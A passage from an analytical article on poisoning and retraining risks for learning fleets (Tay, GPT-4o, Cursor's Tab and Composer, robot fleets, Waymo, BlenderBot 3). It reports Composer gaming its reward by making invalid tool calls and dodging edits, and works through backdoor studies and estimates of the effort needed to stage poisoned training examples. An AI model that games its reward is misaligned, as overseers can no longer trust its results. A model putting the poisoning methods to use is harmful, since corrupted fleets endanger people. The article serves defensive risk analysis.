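2. It searches the fleet's recent successes for the ten stretches that look most similar.
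3. It raises the chance that the policy will train on those stretches and the actions around them.

After each such search, the older priorities shrink to 88% of what they were, so the extra emphasis halves after five or six more searches unless similar failures renew it. With this method, the success rate on phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data.

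This separates two kinds of influence that the chatbot attacks combined. Someone who sabotages a robot's attempts can change what the policy practises but can't insert a bad action, because the policy never imitates failures. Practising the sabotaged step too much might crowd out other things, which seems fairly mild harm. A person who labels attempts has much more power, because marking a botched attempt as a success turns the robot's mistakes into actions to copy. The demonstrations that trained the starting policy are not in the pool at this stage, so only the other robots' successes dilute those mistakes. The busiest robot completed 222 attempts, about 2% of the day's total.

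Retraining sometimes made the policy worse even though nobody attacked the fleet. With 16 robots, the method reached 86.7%, but when the researchers switched off the search and trained on all successes equally, the policy fell from its initial 79.2% to 64.2%. Training with eight robots also made the policy worse. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes may be too limited to cover the situations in which the policy fails. Honest success labels therefore do not guarantee that retraining will improve a robot, just as honest ratings did not guarantee that it would improve GPT-4o.

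More frequent updates didn't always help either. With 16 robots, sending out a new policy every 500 training steps worked best. Sending one every 100 steps reduced the success rate to 75.0%, perhaps because the robots gathered too little experience with each version.

### Rules on learning after sale

European lawmakers have treated learning after sale as a separate risk. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems must also take appropriate measures against attempts to manipulate training data. These duties do not apply yet, and they will not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves largely to the EU's law on vehicle approval. Future rules under that law will have to take the Act's requirements into account. Whether a robot counts as high-risk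 depends on the product and its use.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles in places that include the EU and Japan but not the United States. Manufacturers there need a certified system for managing updates and must protect updates from tampering on their way to the car. They must also check whether each update affects anything the authorities approved and, if so, seek approval for the change. A manufacturer could hardly go through this process every few minutes, so a loop like AgiBot's would be very difficult to use for a road car's driving software in these places. However, the regulation is about delivering software safely and has no rules on who may supply the training data, so a car could receive an approved and protected update that was trained on staged events.

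Learned driving has also fit awkwardly with the rules on how driver-assistance systems should behave. The first reason Tesla lists for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) being incompatible with UN Regulation 171, which sets those rules, is the way its network learns. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law offers another route to approval by allowing exemptions for new technologies that existing rules don't accommodate.

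### Tay beside the fleets

The comparison below is inferred from how each system works. The robot column describes AgiBot's fast experiments, because Physical Intelligence retrains periodically, which is closer to how vehicles are updated. Strangers can interact with vehicle fleets, but those fleets update slowly. The robot fleets update quickly, and so far mainly the developer's own operators have interacted with them. A company that sold fast-learning robots to the public and trained them on what happened in customers' homes would combine Tay's openness to the public with a path from experience to behaviour that is much better documented than Tay's.

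| | Tay | Chatbot retrained on feedback (GPT-4o) | Vehicle fleet | Fast robot fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply experience | Anyone on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe | Any user who rates answers | Consenting owners (Tesla), device owners (comma.ai) or the company's own cars (Waymo) | Robots under the supervision of operators |
| What a stranger controls | The exact words, through the dictation command | A vote on the model's own answers | The scene, but usually not the driver's response | Very little in these experiments |
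| Amount of experience | Undisclosed; Tay posted over 96,000 tweets | Undisclosed; 500 million people used ChatGPT each week | Perhaps 37,000 hours at comma.ai; undisclosed at Tesla and Waymo | 60 robot-hours in four hours, or 9,834 attempts in a day |
| Selection before training | Undisclosed | Largely undisclosed | Upload triggers and labelling, with the exact rules mostly undisclosed | Published rules for sampling, plus success labels |
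| Time from experience to update | Undisclosed, and possibly no update at all | Probably weeks or months | At least two months for one comma.ai release; undisclosed at Tesla and Waymo | Minutes |
| Check before an update | Undisclosed | Yes, but it missed the flattery | Acceptance criteria at Waymo; early users at comma.ai | None between updates in Wang and colleagues' published algorithm |
| One model for everyone | Unknown whether users shared what Tay learned | Yes | Not always, since versions can differ by hardware | Yes, within each experiment |

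## What slower retraining changes for attackers and defenders

People who wanted to provoke Tay could see within seconds whether a message had worked, and they could copy one another because the replies were public. At one message a minute, a single account could have made 960 tries in the sixteen hours before Microsoft took the bot offline. A hundred accounts would have made 96,000, which is about the number of tweets Tay posted.

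Suppose instead that a company sends its cars a new driving policy every six weeks. Someone trying to influence the policy through its training data would then see the results about nine times a year. At comma.ai's recent pace of a release every two or three months, they would see results four to six times a year.

Most attacks need adjusting, so the number of tries matters. Suppose an attack has ten details, each with two options, such as whether to stage a scene by day or at night. There are 1,024 combinations, but an attacker who gets a clear result each time can start with a guess and change one detail per try, keeping whatever helps. If the details don't affect one another, eleven tries are enough. That takes eleven minutes with a chatbot that answers at once, and about fifteen months with the fleet.

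Slower retraining limits how often attackers can react to results, but not how much they can do between releases. An attacker can save time by staging ten versions of a scene at ten junctions before the same release. However, this takes more people and equipment, and the scenes may interfere with each other because they all go into training one policy.

Attackers would also struggle to tell whether their campaign had worked. Suppose the cars stop for no reason on 5% of their passes through a junction, and a staged campaign raises this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, attackers would have to watch about 430 passes before the release and 430 after it, by the standard formula for comparing two rates. If a car from the fleet came by every ten minutes, that would take about 72 hours each time. A jump from 5% to 50% would take only about a dozen passes each time to detect,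 but few attackers would manage that at the first attempt. Even a clear change might come from something else in the release.

Slower retraining doesn't delay mischief that exploits a system's current behaviour. A pedestrian can find out in a minute whether stepping off the kerb stops a driverless car, because the test involves no training. As far as anyone has shown, Tay's users did much the same, drawing out the chatbot's existing behaviour without retraining it.

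Attackers can also rehearse their attacks. Because comma.ai's openpilot is open source, an attacker could run each new version on recorded video at home. With enough computing power, they could train a similar model on their own staged clips and see what it learned without waiting for the company to retrain its own. But what works on a substitute may fail on the real system, as with Weeks and colleagues' adaptive attacker.

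### Stored examples can wait

An attacker who already knows what to do has little need for quick results. If a developer trains on a year of recordings, a clip from January counts as much as one from December.

An attacker can even hide better by working slowly. In one of Hillel and colleagues' tests, an attack worked with a hundred hostile ratings. Spread over six weeks, that would be two or three a day, too few to stand out in anyone's traffic. The developer benefits from the six weeks only if somebody uses them to inspect the data.

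How long a bad example stays dangerous depends on which data the developer keeps. The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains on a rolling window of recent successes, so each attempt eventually drops out of the training data. A car company has more reason to keep old recordings, because rare scenes are valuable and hard to replace.

### Cursor's models, which retrain several times a day

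Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor, suggests the programmer's next edit, which they can accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They write that most other providers release a new model every few months.

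Tab learns from what users accept and reject. In a simplified version of the scoring, the model gains 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and scores 0 when it shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average score for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time.

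This gives a rough idea of what an attacker would need. Suppose ordinary users accept a certain bad suggestion 10% of the time. If an attacker who always accepts it accounts for a share $s$ of its appearances, the overall rate is $0.1(1-s) + s$, which passes 25% once $s$ exceeds one-sixth. Nobody could supply a sixth of Tab's total traffic. But if the suggestion comes up only in code that uses one obscure library, a handful of people might be enough. (Cursor's real scoring is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account, so the threshold is only illustrative.)

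Cursor updates so often for a mathematical reason. Training follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward over suggestions from the current model, $s$ is now the state of the user's code, $a$ is the suggestion, $R$ is its score, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. Once training has changed the weights, the old votes rate the previous model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release the new model to get fresh votes.

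The attacker's old votes also become useless. To maintain a bad suggestion, the attacker has to keep voting for it while ordinary users keep rejecting it. By contrast, periodic retraining on stored data gives attackers little feedback but retains their examples.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported that Cursor releases a new version of Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, as often as every five hours. For each version, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current one, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In six weeks, Composer could go through about 200 versions, and Tab more than 500.

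An attacker would gain less from this speed than those numbers imply. Even the improvements Cursor was aiming for were small. In comparison tests on users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor sees a huge number of interactions, so it can measure such changes, but one user with one account usually can't.

Composer learned to exploit its reward signal in two ways, and users caused neither. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as the command for reading a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. If success scores +1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success is worth −0.4 on average, while a discarded example is worth 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as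 failures.

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to pull off with real users than in a simulator, because people who are trying to get work done are less forgiving. This is persuasive for a coding assistant that stops writing code, but less so for a fault that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or one they can't see, such as a security flaw in code that otherwise works.

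### Robots at the same speed

Robot companies have a stronger reason than Cursor to learn in the field, since developers can simulate a programmer's computer much more faithfully than a kitchen. AgiBot's experimental fleets already update their models faster than Cursor does. In *SOP*, the central computer publishes new weights every 25 training steps.

If a company sold such robots to the public, the time each attempt takes would become the main limit on trial and error. Each robot in the 96-robot experiment finished a labelled attempt about every four minutes. A customer who sabotaged every attempt would get about 240 tries in sixteen hours, a quarter of the figure for Tay. The customer could also watch the robot at home to see whether its behaviour changed. The size of a large fleet would usually keep one household's effect tiny, but the delay in retraining would add almost no protection.

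Engineers can't physically test every version when a fleet gets new weights every few minutes. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so the 120 trials in the 96-robot study, split between two robots, take two to three hours per policy, not counting the time to reset the table. Cursor, by contrast, can fit automated tests into a five-hour cycle.

A company could train continuously but release a new version only once a day, after testing it. This might not reduce performance much. With 16 robots, sending out a new policy every 1,500 training steps instead of every 500 lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 80.0%, but with 120 trials per test, that difference could be due to chance.

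A robot fleet could also have a problem like Composer's broken tool calls. In the 96-robot system, a fault during an attempt erases that attempt before it reaches training. One such fault, a joint reaching its limit, may well happen more often when the policy is doing badly. If so, the system would lose some of the worst attempts and have fewer failures to guide what the policy practises. Faults accounted for only 1.3% of robot time in that experiment, so the effect there was probably small.

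An operator currently labels every attempt as a success or failure, so a person sees each one. *SOP* names automatic success detection as a future direction, which would save a lot of labour but remove the person most likely to notice something odd.

### How many encounters it takes to notice a fault

Suppose a fault appears once in every $N$ encounters with some situation. The chance of not seeing it in $n$ encounters is

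$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/N}$$

For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the chance of never seeing it has to fall to 5%, which gives $n = N\ln 20$, or about $3N$.

At Tay's posting rate, a fault in one tweet per thousand would show up after about 3,000 tweets, or half an hour, and anyone on Twitter could recognise an insult. A driving fault may appear only in a particular scene. If the whole fleet meets that scene three times a week and the fault appears in one encounter out of 20, the company needs about 60 encounters, or 20 weeks, to see it.

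That assumes somebody recognises the fault every time it occurs. If the company notices only one in ten occurrences, the number rises to $30N$, or almost four years in this example. A backdoor is worse still, because if its cue never appears in ordinary traffic, ordinary driving will not reveal the fault before the attacker uses it.

By the same formula, a tester needs about $3N$ trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in $N$ trials. After 120 trials without a failure, the tester can rule out only faults that occur more than about once in 40 trials.

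### Waymo's cars and the school buses

In 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the fault. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking vehicles with priority, including buses. A new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

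The Waymo case is evidence about how long it takes to correct a fleet. There is no sign that anyone attacked Waymo or that bad training data caused the fault.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days from the first known incident |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the faulty release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September | −33 |
| 22 September | A car passes a bus in the first known incident | 0 |
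| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars get the fix | 44 |
| 17 November | The last of 3,067 cars gets the fix | 56 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |

Waymo finished its update eight weeks after the first known incident, whereas Microsoft withdrew Tay sixteen hours after launch. Waymo spent most of the eight weeks recognising the problem and preparing a fix. Once it had decided to act, it updated every car within 18 days. It filed the legal recall after the repair, so the filing date would make its response look slower than it was.

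The fault was fairly easy to see. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that meant 2,000 a week, the cars had about 14,000 encounters between 25 September and 14 November, and in that time received the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. That is about one citation per 1,200 encounters, although the fault must have been more common, since the first known incident didn't lead to a citation. At one in 1,200, the $3N$ rule gives 3,600 encounters, or just under two weeks. Waymo's monitoring picked up an incident about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet, but engineers didn't identify the underlying fault until October, while looking into a rise in such incidents.

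Outsiders helped expose the mistake. Media reports prompted the investigation NHTSA opened in October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At least some Austin school buses also carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. Few other driving mistakes have cameras set up to record them, and a saboteur would presumably choose one that doesn't.

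Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet, but that can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

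The fix may therefore have worked while a different fault caused the same violation. In November 2026, a year after the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wants to know what caused those incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

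If that covers about 20 weeks of school at 2,000 encounters a week, the true citation rate is probably below one in 13,000, which would be a large improvement. But the count comes from the company itself and includes only citations, not all violations.

### Restricting the cars before repairing them

Microsoft could withdraw Tay because nobody depended on it. A company that runs a fleet can also stop its cars, but it can often do something less drastic. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove in. That day, the company barred its cars from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still working on a permanent repair when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

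A restriction on where cars drive works before anyone understands the fault, but only if the company can describe where the fault occurs. Deciding when to lift it can also be difficult. In April 2026, after six incidents in which cars had passed ramp closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began updating the software on 16 June and finished on 29 June, almost six weeks after the second restriction.

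Restrictions also cost money and inconvenience passengers, so companies don't always accept them. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused.

Waymo also has the advantage of owning every car. A company that has sold its cars or robots may be able to update their software, but its customers will object if their machines stop working for six weeks.

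### Restoring an old version and removing bad data

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Waymo instead wrote a fix for its school bus problem, perhaps because restoring an older version would also have undone unrelated improvements. In a fleet, those may include repairs to other dangerous faults.

Frequent updates give a developer many old versions to choose from. Suppose it has kept 200, can reproduce the fault in a test, and knows that the fault persisted once it had appeared. It can find the first bad version in at most eight tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. Each update in *SOP* takes up about 780 megabytes, so 200 of them would fit on a laptop. But the developer has to know which scene to test, and if it hasn't discovered a backdoor's cue, it can't tell a good version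 from a bad one this way.

Restoring old weights also leaves the bad examples in the training data, so the developer has to delete them and retrain from a version of the model they did not affect. Machine unlearning, which takes less computation than retraining, alters a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data.

Researchers have tested unlearning on image classifiers, with mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) compares several methods on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after an attacker had mislabelled some of the images or planted a backdoor. The results depended heavily on the type of attack and its settings. When the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer remove their influence without making the model less accurate. The researchers also assumed that the developer had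 already identified the poisoned images.

A developer may find only some of the poisoned examples. According to *Potion* (2024), even complete retraining then fails, because the remaining examples teach the new model the same backdoor. If an attacker has staged 1,000 clips and the developer finds 90% of them, 100 are left, which may still be enough to teach the backdoor.

Good records help a developer who discovers one sabotaged attempt find others. The 96-robot system tags each attempt with an identifier for the software process that controlled the robot, so the developer can search for other attempts from the same machine. On a road, a stranger's staged scenes may reach the company through many different cars, so searching by place and time would work better, at least against someone who always uses the same junction.

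Deleting bad examples may not undo their effect if the model has gone on learning from its own behaviour. Suppose somebody labels a clumsy way of closing a box as a success. The policy copies it, and some of the new attempts succeed anyway, so they enter the training data with correct labels. By the time the original attempt drops out of the rolling window, the robots may have produced hundreds more like it. The developer would then have to restart from a version that predates the habit and discard everything the fleet has recorded since, including useful attempts.

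## What it costs to stage misleading experience in the physical world

Getting hostile examples into a chatbot's training data takes little effort. If a company trains on 1% of the messages that users send to its chatbot, an attacker who wants 250 hostile messages in the training data has to send about 25,000. A program that sends one a second would finish in seven hours, and a person typing one every 20 seconds would need about three and a half weeks of full-time work.

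Staging a misleading road scene takes people, objects and time, and it has no effect unless a car from the right fleet drives past and records it. It's also riskier than sending messages to a chatbot, because someone who steps in front of cars may get hurt and blocking a road can lead to arrest. Participants also have difficulty staying anonymous, because the cameras that have to record the scene will usually record them too.

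Developers who want unusual scenes for honest reasons also find them hard to stage. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time and that nobody can deliberately stage them at scale "for safety, cost, and legal reasons". An attacker may not care about safety or the law, but still has to pay for the staging.

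The paper's solution is to generate dangerous scenes with software and train the driving model on them. An attacker on the street has to stage each scene in front of a real camera. For rare situations, a developer may therefore be able to produce good examples much more easily than an outsider can produce bad ones, whereas with chatbots both can generate thousands of texts.

### How many stagings an attacker would need

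A rough estimate of the number of stagings is

$$\text{stagings needed} = \frac{n}{v \cdot u \cdot k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples the attacker wants, and $v$ is the number of fleet vehicles that pass each staging. The variable $u$ is the chance that a passing vehicle uploads its recording, and $k$ is the chance that the developer keeps an uploaded recording for training.

Suppose the attacker wants 250 examples, 5% of passes lead to an upload, and the developer keeps 20% of uploads. Each pass then has a 1% chance of producing a training example. These numbers are invented, since the companies don't publish the real ones. The last column of the table assumes each staging takes one person an hour.

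| Fleet vehicles passing each staging | Stagings needed | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | About 12 years, full-time |
| 10 | 2,500 | About 15 months |
| 500 | 50 | Just over a week |

The attacker needs 25,000 passes in every row, and the rows differ only in $v$, the number of passes each staging covers. A person who pretends to step into the road has to do it again for every car, so $v$ is 1 even on a busy road. If a fleet car came by every ten minutes and the person never took a break, 25,000 performances would take about two years of full-time work. An object left at the roadside can cover 500 passes with nobody there. The effort an attack takes therefore depends mostly on whether the scene needs a person.

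Leaving an object in place takes time too. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in 2023 that Waymo had about 100 cars on the city's streets at any given time. If each of them passed a particular junction once a day, 500 passes would take five days, and somebody might well remove the object before then. Waymo's fleet has grown a lot since, so the wait would now be shorter.

### Why the estimate could be far off

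Repeated views of one scene are not independent examples. If 500 cars film the same object on the same corner, the five clips that survive selection will look very similar. A developer who removes near-duplicates might keep only one, in which case the attacker needs about 250 stagings instead of 50. If the developer keeps all five, they may teach the network a lot about that corner but little about anywhere else. (This isn't always a disadvantage for the attacker. In the chatbot experiments, a backdoor worked better when the hostile messages resembled each other.)

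The formula also counts every recorded scene as a success, even though a policy that imitates human drivers learns from how the driver responded. If only one driver in ten reacts as the attacker wants, the attacker must stage ten times as many scenes. The other nine clips then show the network how to handle the scene properly, so the attack may help the company.

Upload triggers tend to select unusual scenes, which could help the attacker. If half of all passes led to an upload, instead of 5%, the attacker would need only a tenth as many stagings.

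The least certain number is $n$, because the figure of 250 comes from research on language models and nobody has shown that it applies to driving. If the share of poisoned data matters rather than the number of poisoned examples, 1% of comma.ai's 2.24 million segments would be 22,400 examples, which would take 2.24 million passes at 100 passes per example.

However, the influence of staged examples depends mainly on how many ordinary examples there are of the same kind of situation. If 0.03% of comma.ai's segments showed safety-critical interactions, that would be about 670 segments, and an attacker who added 250 staged ones would have supplied about 27% of the total. The physical effort of staging therefore protects a fleet least in the situations where it has the least experience, although a near-crash is also the most dangerous thing an attacker could stage.

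### Experiments with edited recordings

Researchers have corrupted driving and robot models with small amounts of poisoned data, but they often edit recordings instead of staging events. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a driving system in which one network predicts the next few frames of video and another uses those predictions to plan the car's path. The poisoned clips showed a delivery rider in a yellow helmet approaching, then left the rider out of the later frames that the first network had to predict.

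When 5% of the training clips were poisoned, the system predicted a road without the rider and planned to keep going in 86.2% of tests with the rider in view. It did so in 70.0% of tests when 2.5% of the clips were poisoned and in 12.5% after clean training. A rider in blue triggered the same behaviour in 24.6% of tests, so the cue was fairly specific. The system still performed normally when no rider was present.

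Shuai and colleagues changed only what the system expected other road users to do, and left the driving that the planning network learned from unaltered. This supports the earlier point that a stranger has more influence over the parts of a system that learn to predict other people. However, they tested only one open-source system, and they evaluated its planned paths on recorded video rather than in a moving car.

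Experiments with edited data also show little about what someone could achieve on a street, because editing lets researchers create examples that nobody could stage at any price, such as a rider vanishing in the middle of the road. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) used a nearby vehicle's manoeuvre as the cue. A real driver could perform the manoeuvre, but the researchers also changed the road layout in the poisoned examples to make them look natural.

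*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) also uses the movements of other vehicles as the cue, but it tests poisoning rates of 10% to 40%. Cues that involved more vehicles needed higher rates. For comma.ai, even 10% would mean more than 200,000 segments, and several drivers would have to coordinate their movements in each one.

Robot datasets are smaller, so an attacker needs fewer examples to poison a given share of the data. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a low-cost robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a target. They made three poisoned episodes by editing existing recordings and added them to 320 clean ones, so about 1% of the data was poisoned. When an instruction contained a cue word, the arm never completed the task. Without the cue word, it succeeded about half the time, as it had before the attack.

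A single poisoned episode cut the success rate to 6.7% when the cue word appeared. The effect is smaller than it sounds, because the unpoisoned model succeeded only 27.8% of the time with the same odd word in its instructions. The experiment also covered just one task and one model.

Bühler and Schutera were worried about LeRobot, a platform where people share robot recordings for others to train on. Its community dataset contained about 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets. At the same poisoning rate, an attacker would need about 230 episodes, or roughly five datasets of average size. The attacker wouldn't need a robot, though whether the attack would work at that scale is an open question.

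Edited files are a realistic threat wherever strangers can upload recordings. To use them against Waymo, an attacker would have to break into the company's systems or one of its cars, and someone who can do that doesn't have to pay for physical staging.

### Objects that stay by the road

The cheapest physical attack uses a fixed object that the fleet drives past. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) tested this in a driving simulator in *Bait and Switch*. They trained a network to recognise the colour of traffic lights in one simulated town, then retrained it in another town with 37 lights. During the retraining, billboards beside some lights showed pictures that matched the light's colour.

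Every label in the data was correct, but the network learned to use the billboard pictures as well as the lights. With billboards at five of the 37 lights, its accuracy fell from 98.25% to 69% when the researchers later changed which picture went with which colour. When they moved the billboards to lights that had not had one during training, accuracy was still only 75%, so the network hadn't just memorised five places.

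This is the best evidence that the cost of staging an attack in the physical world can fail to protect a fleet. Each extra car that passes a billboard costs the attacker nothing, and a person checking the labels would find no errors. But the experiment's conditions favored the attacker, because all the retraining data came from one small town. There were about 37,000 images, or roughly ten minutes of video if the simulator saved every frame. A company that collects data in many cities would have images of thousands of other lights, which would dilute the effect of the five. An attacker who buys advertising space near a junction also leaves a record of the purchase.

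The attack is more plausible against a company adapting its cars to a new town, as in the experiment, because a few junctions might supply much of the local data early on.

### Owners and operators

Some people supply training data just by using the product. Suppose the owner of a car that shares data drives through the same junction 600 times a year and always does something odd there, such as slowing down for no reason. If each pass has a 1% chance of becoming a training example, the owner supplies six a year on average. One owner would need about 42 years to supply 250 examples, and 42 owners would need about a year.

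If the car uploaded every pass, 1,250 passes would be enough, which would take one owner about two years or a dozen owners about two months. Devices from comma.ai upload by default, so they are closer to this case.

These drivers spend almost nothing, because they would have made the trips anyway. They also control both the scene and the response to it, so they don't depend on other people reacting badly. Their main weakness is that all their examples come from a few identifiable cars.

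*FedWM-Guard* (2026) considers dishonest vehicles in a fleet that uses federated learning, in which each car trains on its own data and sends back changes to the shared model. The attacker controls some of the fleet's authenticated vehicles, can coordinate them, and knows how the developer combines the changes. Authentication doesn't help much, because it confirms only which vehicle sent a change, not that the experience behind it was honest. Tesla and comma.ai collect recordings instead, which gives a dishonest owner less direct control over the model.

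Robot operators can do even more with a few examples. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks, a poisoning rate of about 1%. The poisoned demonstrations were meant to make the robot ignore its instructions whenever a real blue cup was on the table and put the cup on a plate instead.

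The robot did this in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed at its assigned task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its tasks 60% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a robot with no poisoned training. Eight misleading demonstrations were enough to change a physical robot's behavior, and someone could perform them in an afternoon.

However, the attacker in this study also controlled how the model trained, which an ordinary operator would not. In simulation, simpler attacks that used ordinary training with 1% poisoned demonstrations mixed in were much less effective. The best of them got robots to complete the attacker's task in 15.5% of trials on average.

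Attackers could sabotage a robot much more easily than they could control it. With one of the simpler attacks, a robot model completed the attacker's task in 17.2% of simulated trials but failed at its assigned task in 79.5%. The clean version of that model failed 5.8% of the time when the same object was present. But the attack also made the model noticeably worse at its normal work, so a developer would have had some warning.

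A higher poisoning rate probably makes an attack more likely to succeed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, poisoned 4% of the recordings they used from a real robot arm. Their robot carried out the attacker's task in half of the real-world trials when it saw a particular object and received a particular phrase. An adapted version of this method reached a 15.5% success rate with 1% poisoning in Huang and colleagues' simulations, but the robots and tasks were different, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole gap.

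Physical cost offers little protection against a person whose job is to demonstrate tasks, or against customers if a company trains on their demonstrations.

### Crowds

A large group can spread the burden of an attack so widely that each person barely notices it. In the example with one passing car per staging, 2,500 people who each did the same thing in front of ten cars would supply all 25,000 passes. They could do this without a plan if they shared a habit or grievance.

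Cheap devices can sometimes replace the crowd. In a stunt he revealed in 2020, the artist Simon Weckert wheeled 99 phones around Berlin and made Google Maps show traffic jams that didn't exist, according to The Next Web. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis with traffic cones dozens of times to protest against the cars being tested in their city, KQED reported. Neither action is known to have corrupted a driving policy.

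Protesters usually want an effect people can see the same day, so they have little reason to target a company's training data. They might still affect it by accident if a protest became common enough. A grievance could last for years, and people who dislike self-driving cars can keep stepping in front of them without knowing anything about machine learning.

Shared habits are probably a more common influence than protests, because nobody has to spend money or be angry. If most drivers in a town roll through a particular stop sign, a policy that imitates drivers may learn to do the same. But the developer can't treat every local habit as contamination. A car that has learned to slow down at a junction where pedestrians often step out without looking is driving well.

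## What filtering and release tests catch and miss

A developer who trains on public data has to decide which data to trust, and Meta's work on BlenderBot 3 is the best-documented attempt. Meta opened the chatbot to adults in the United States on a public website on 5 August 2022. Users could like or dislike each reply and give a reason for a dislike. A classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's messages and the bot's replies, and if either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject.

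The bot still gave offensive answers almost immediately. Four days after the launch, Meyer (2022) compared the bot with Tay in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reporting that it had repeated anti-Semitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election.

BlenderBot 3 had not learned any of this from its new users. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in a first-page footnote to *BlenderBot 3* that training happens in "successive large batches" and that "the model is not updated online". On 8 August, Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, added a note to the launch post, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), saying that the company had collected 70,000 conversations "which we will use" to improve the bot, so the retraining was still to come. The offensive answers must have come from the bot's earlier training (which included Reddit discussions),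 from web pages it found, or from following a user's lead.

Meta made the mistake easy by saying in its launch post that the bot became better and safer as more people interacted with it. The main learning experiments in Shuster and colleagues' report, however, used paid crowdworkers.

### What the public gave BlenderBot 3

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, released 353,000 of the conversations, with 6.2 million messages and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. They report that about 30% of participants were adversarial or toxic. This figure is rough. A conversation counted as adversarial if a classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages as unsafe, a cut-off that they call relatively arbitrary. In a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, two flagged messages were enough. Of the 227,000 conversations that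 they analysed in detail, 26% met the definition.

Dropping all the adversarial conversations would have left about a third of the inappropriate human messages in place. Crowdworkers rated 23% of the human messages in those conversations as inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the rest, but the rest contained more than twice as many human messages.

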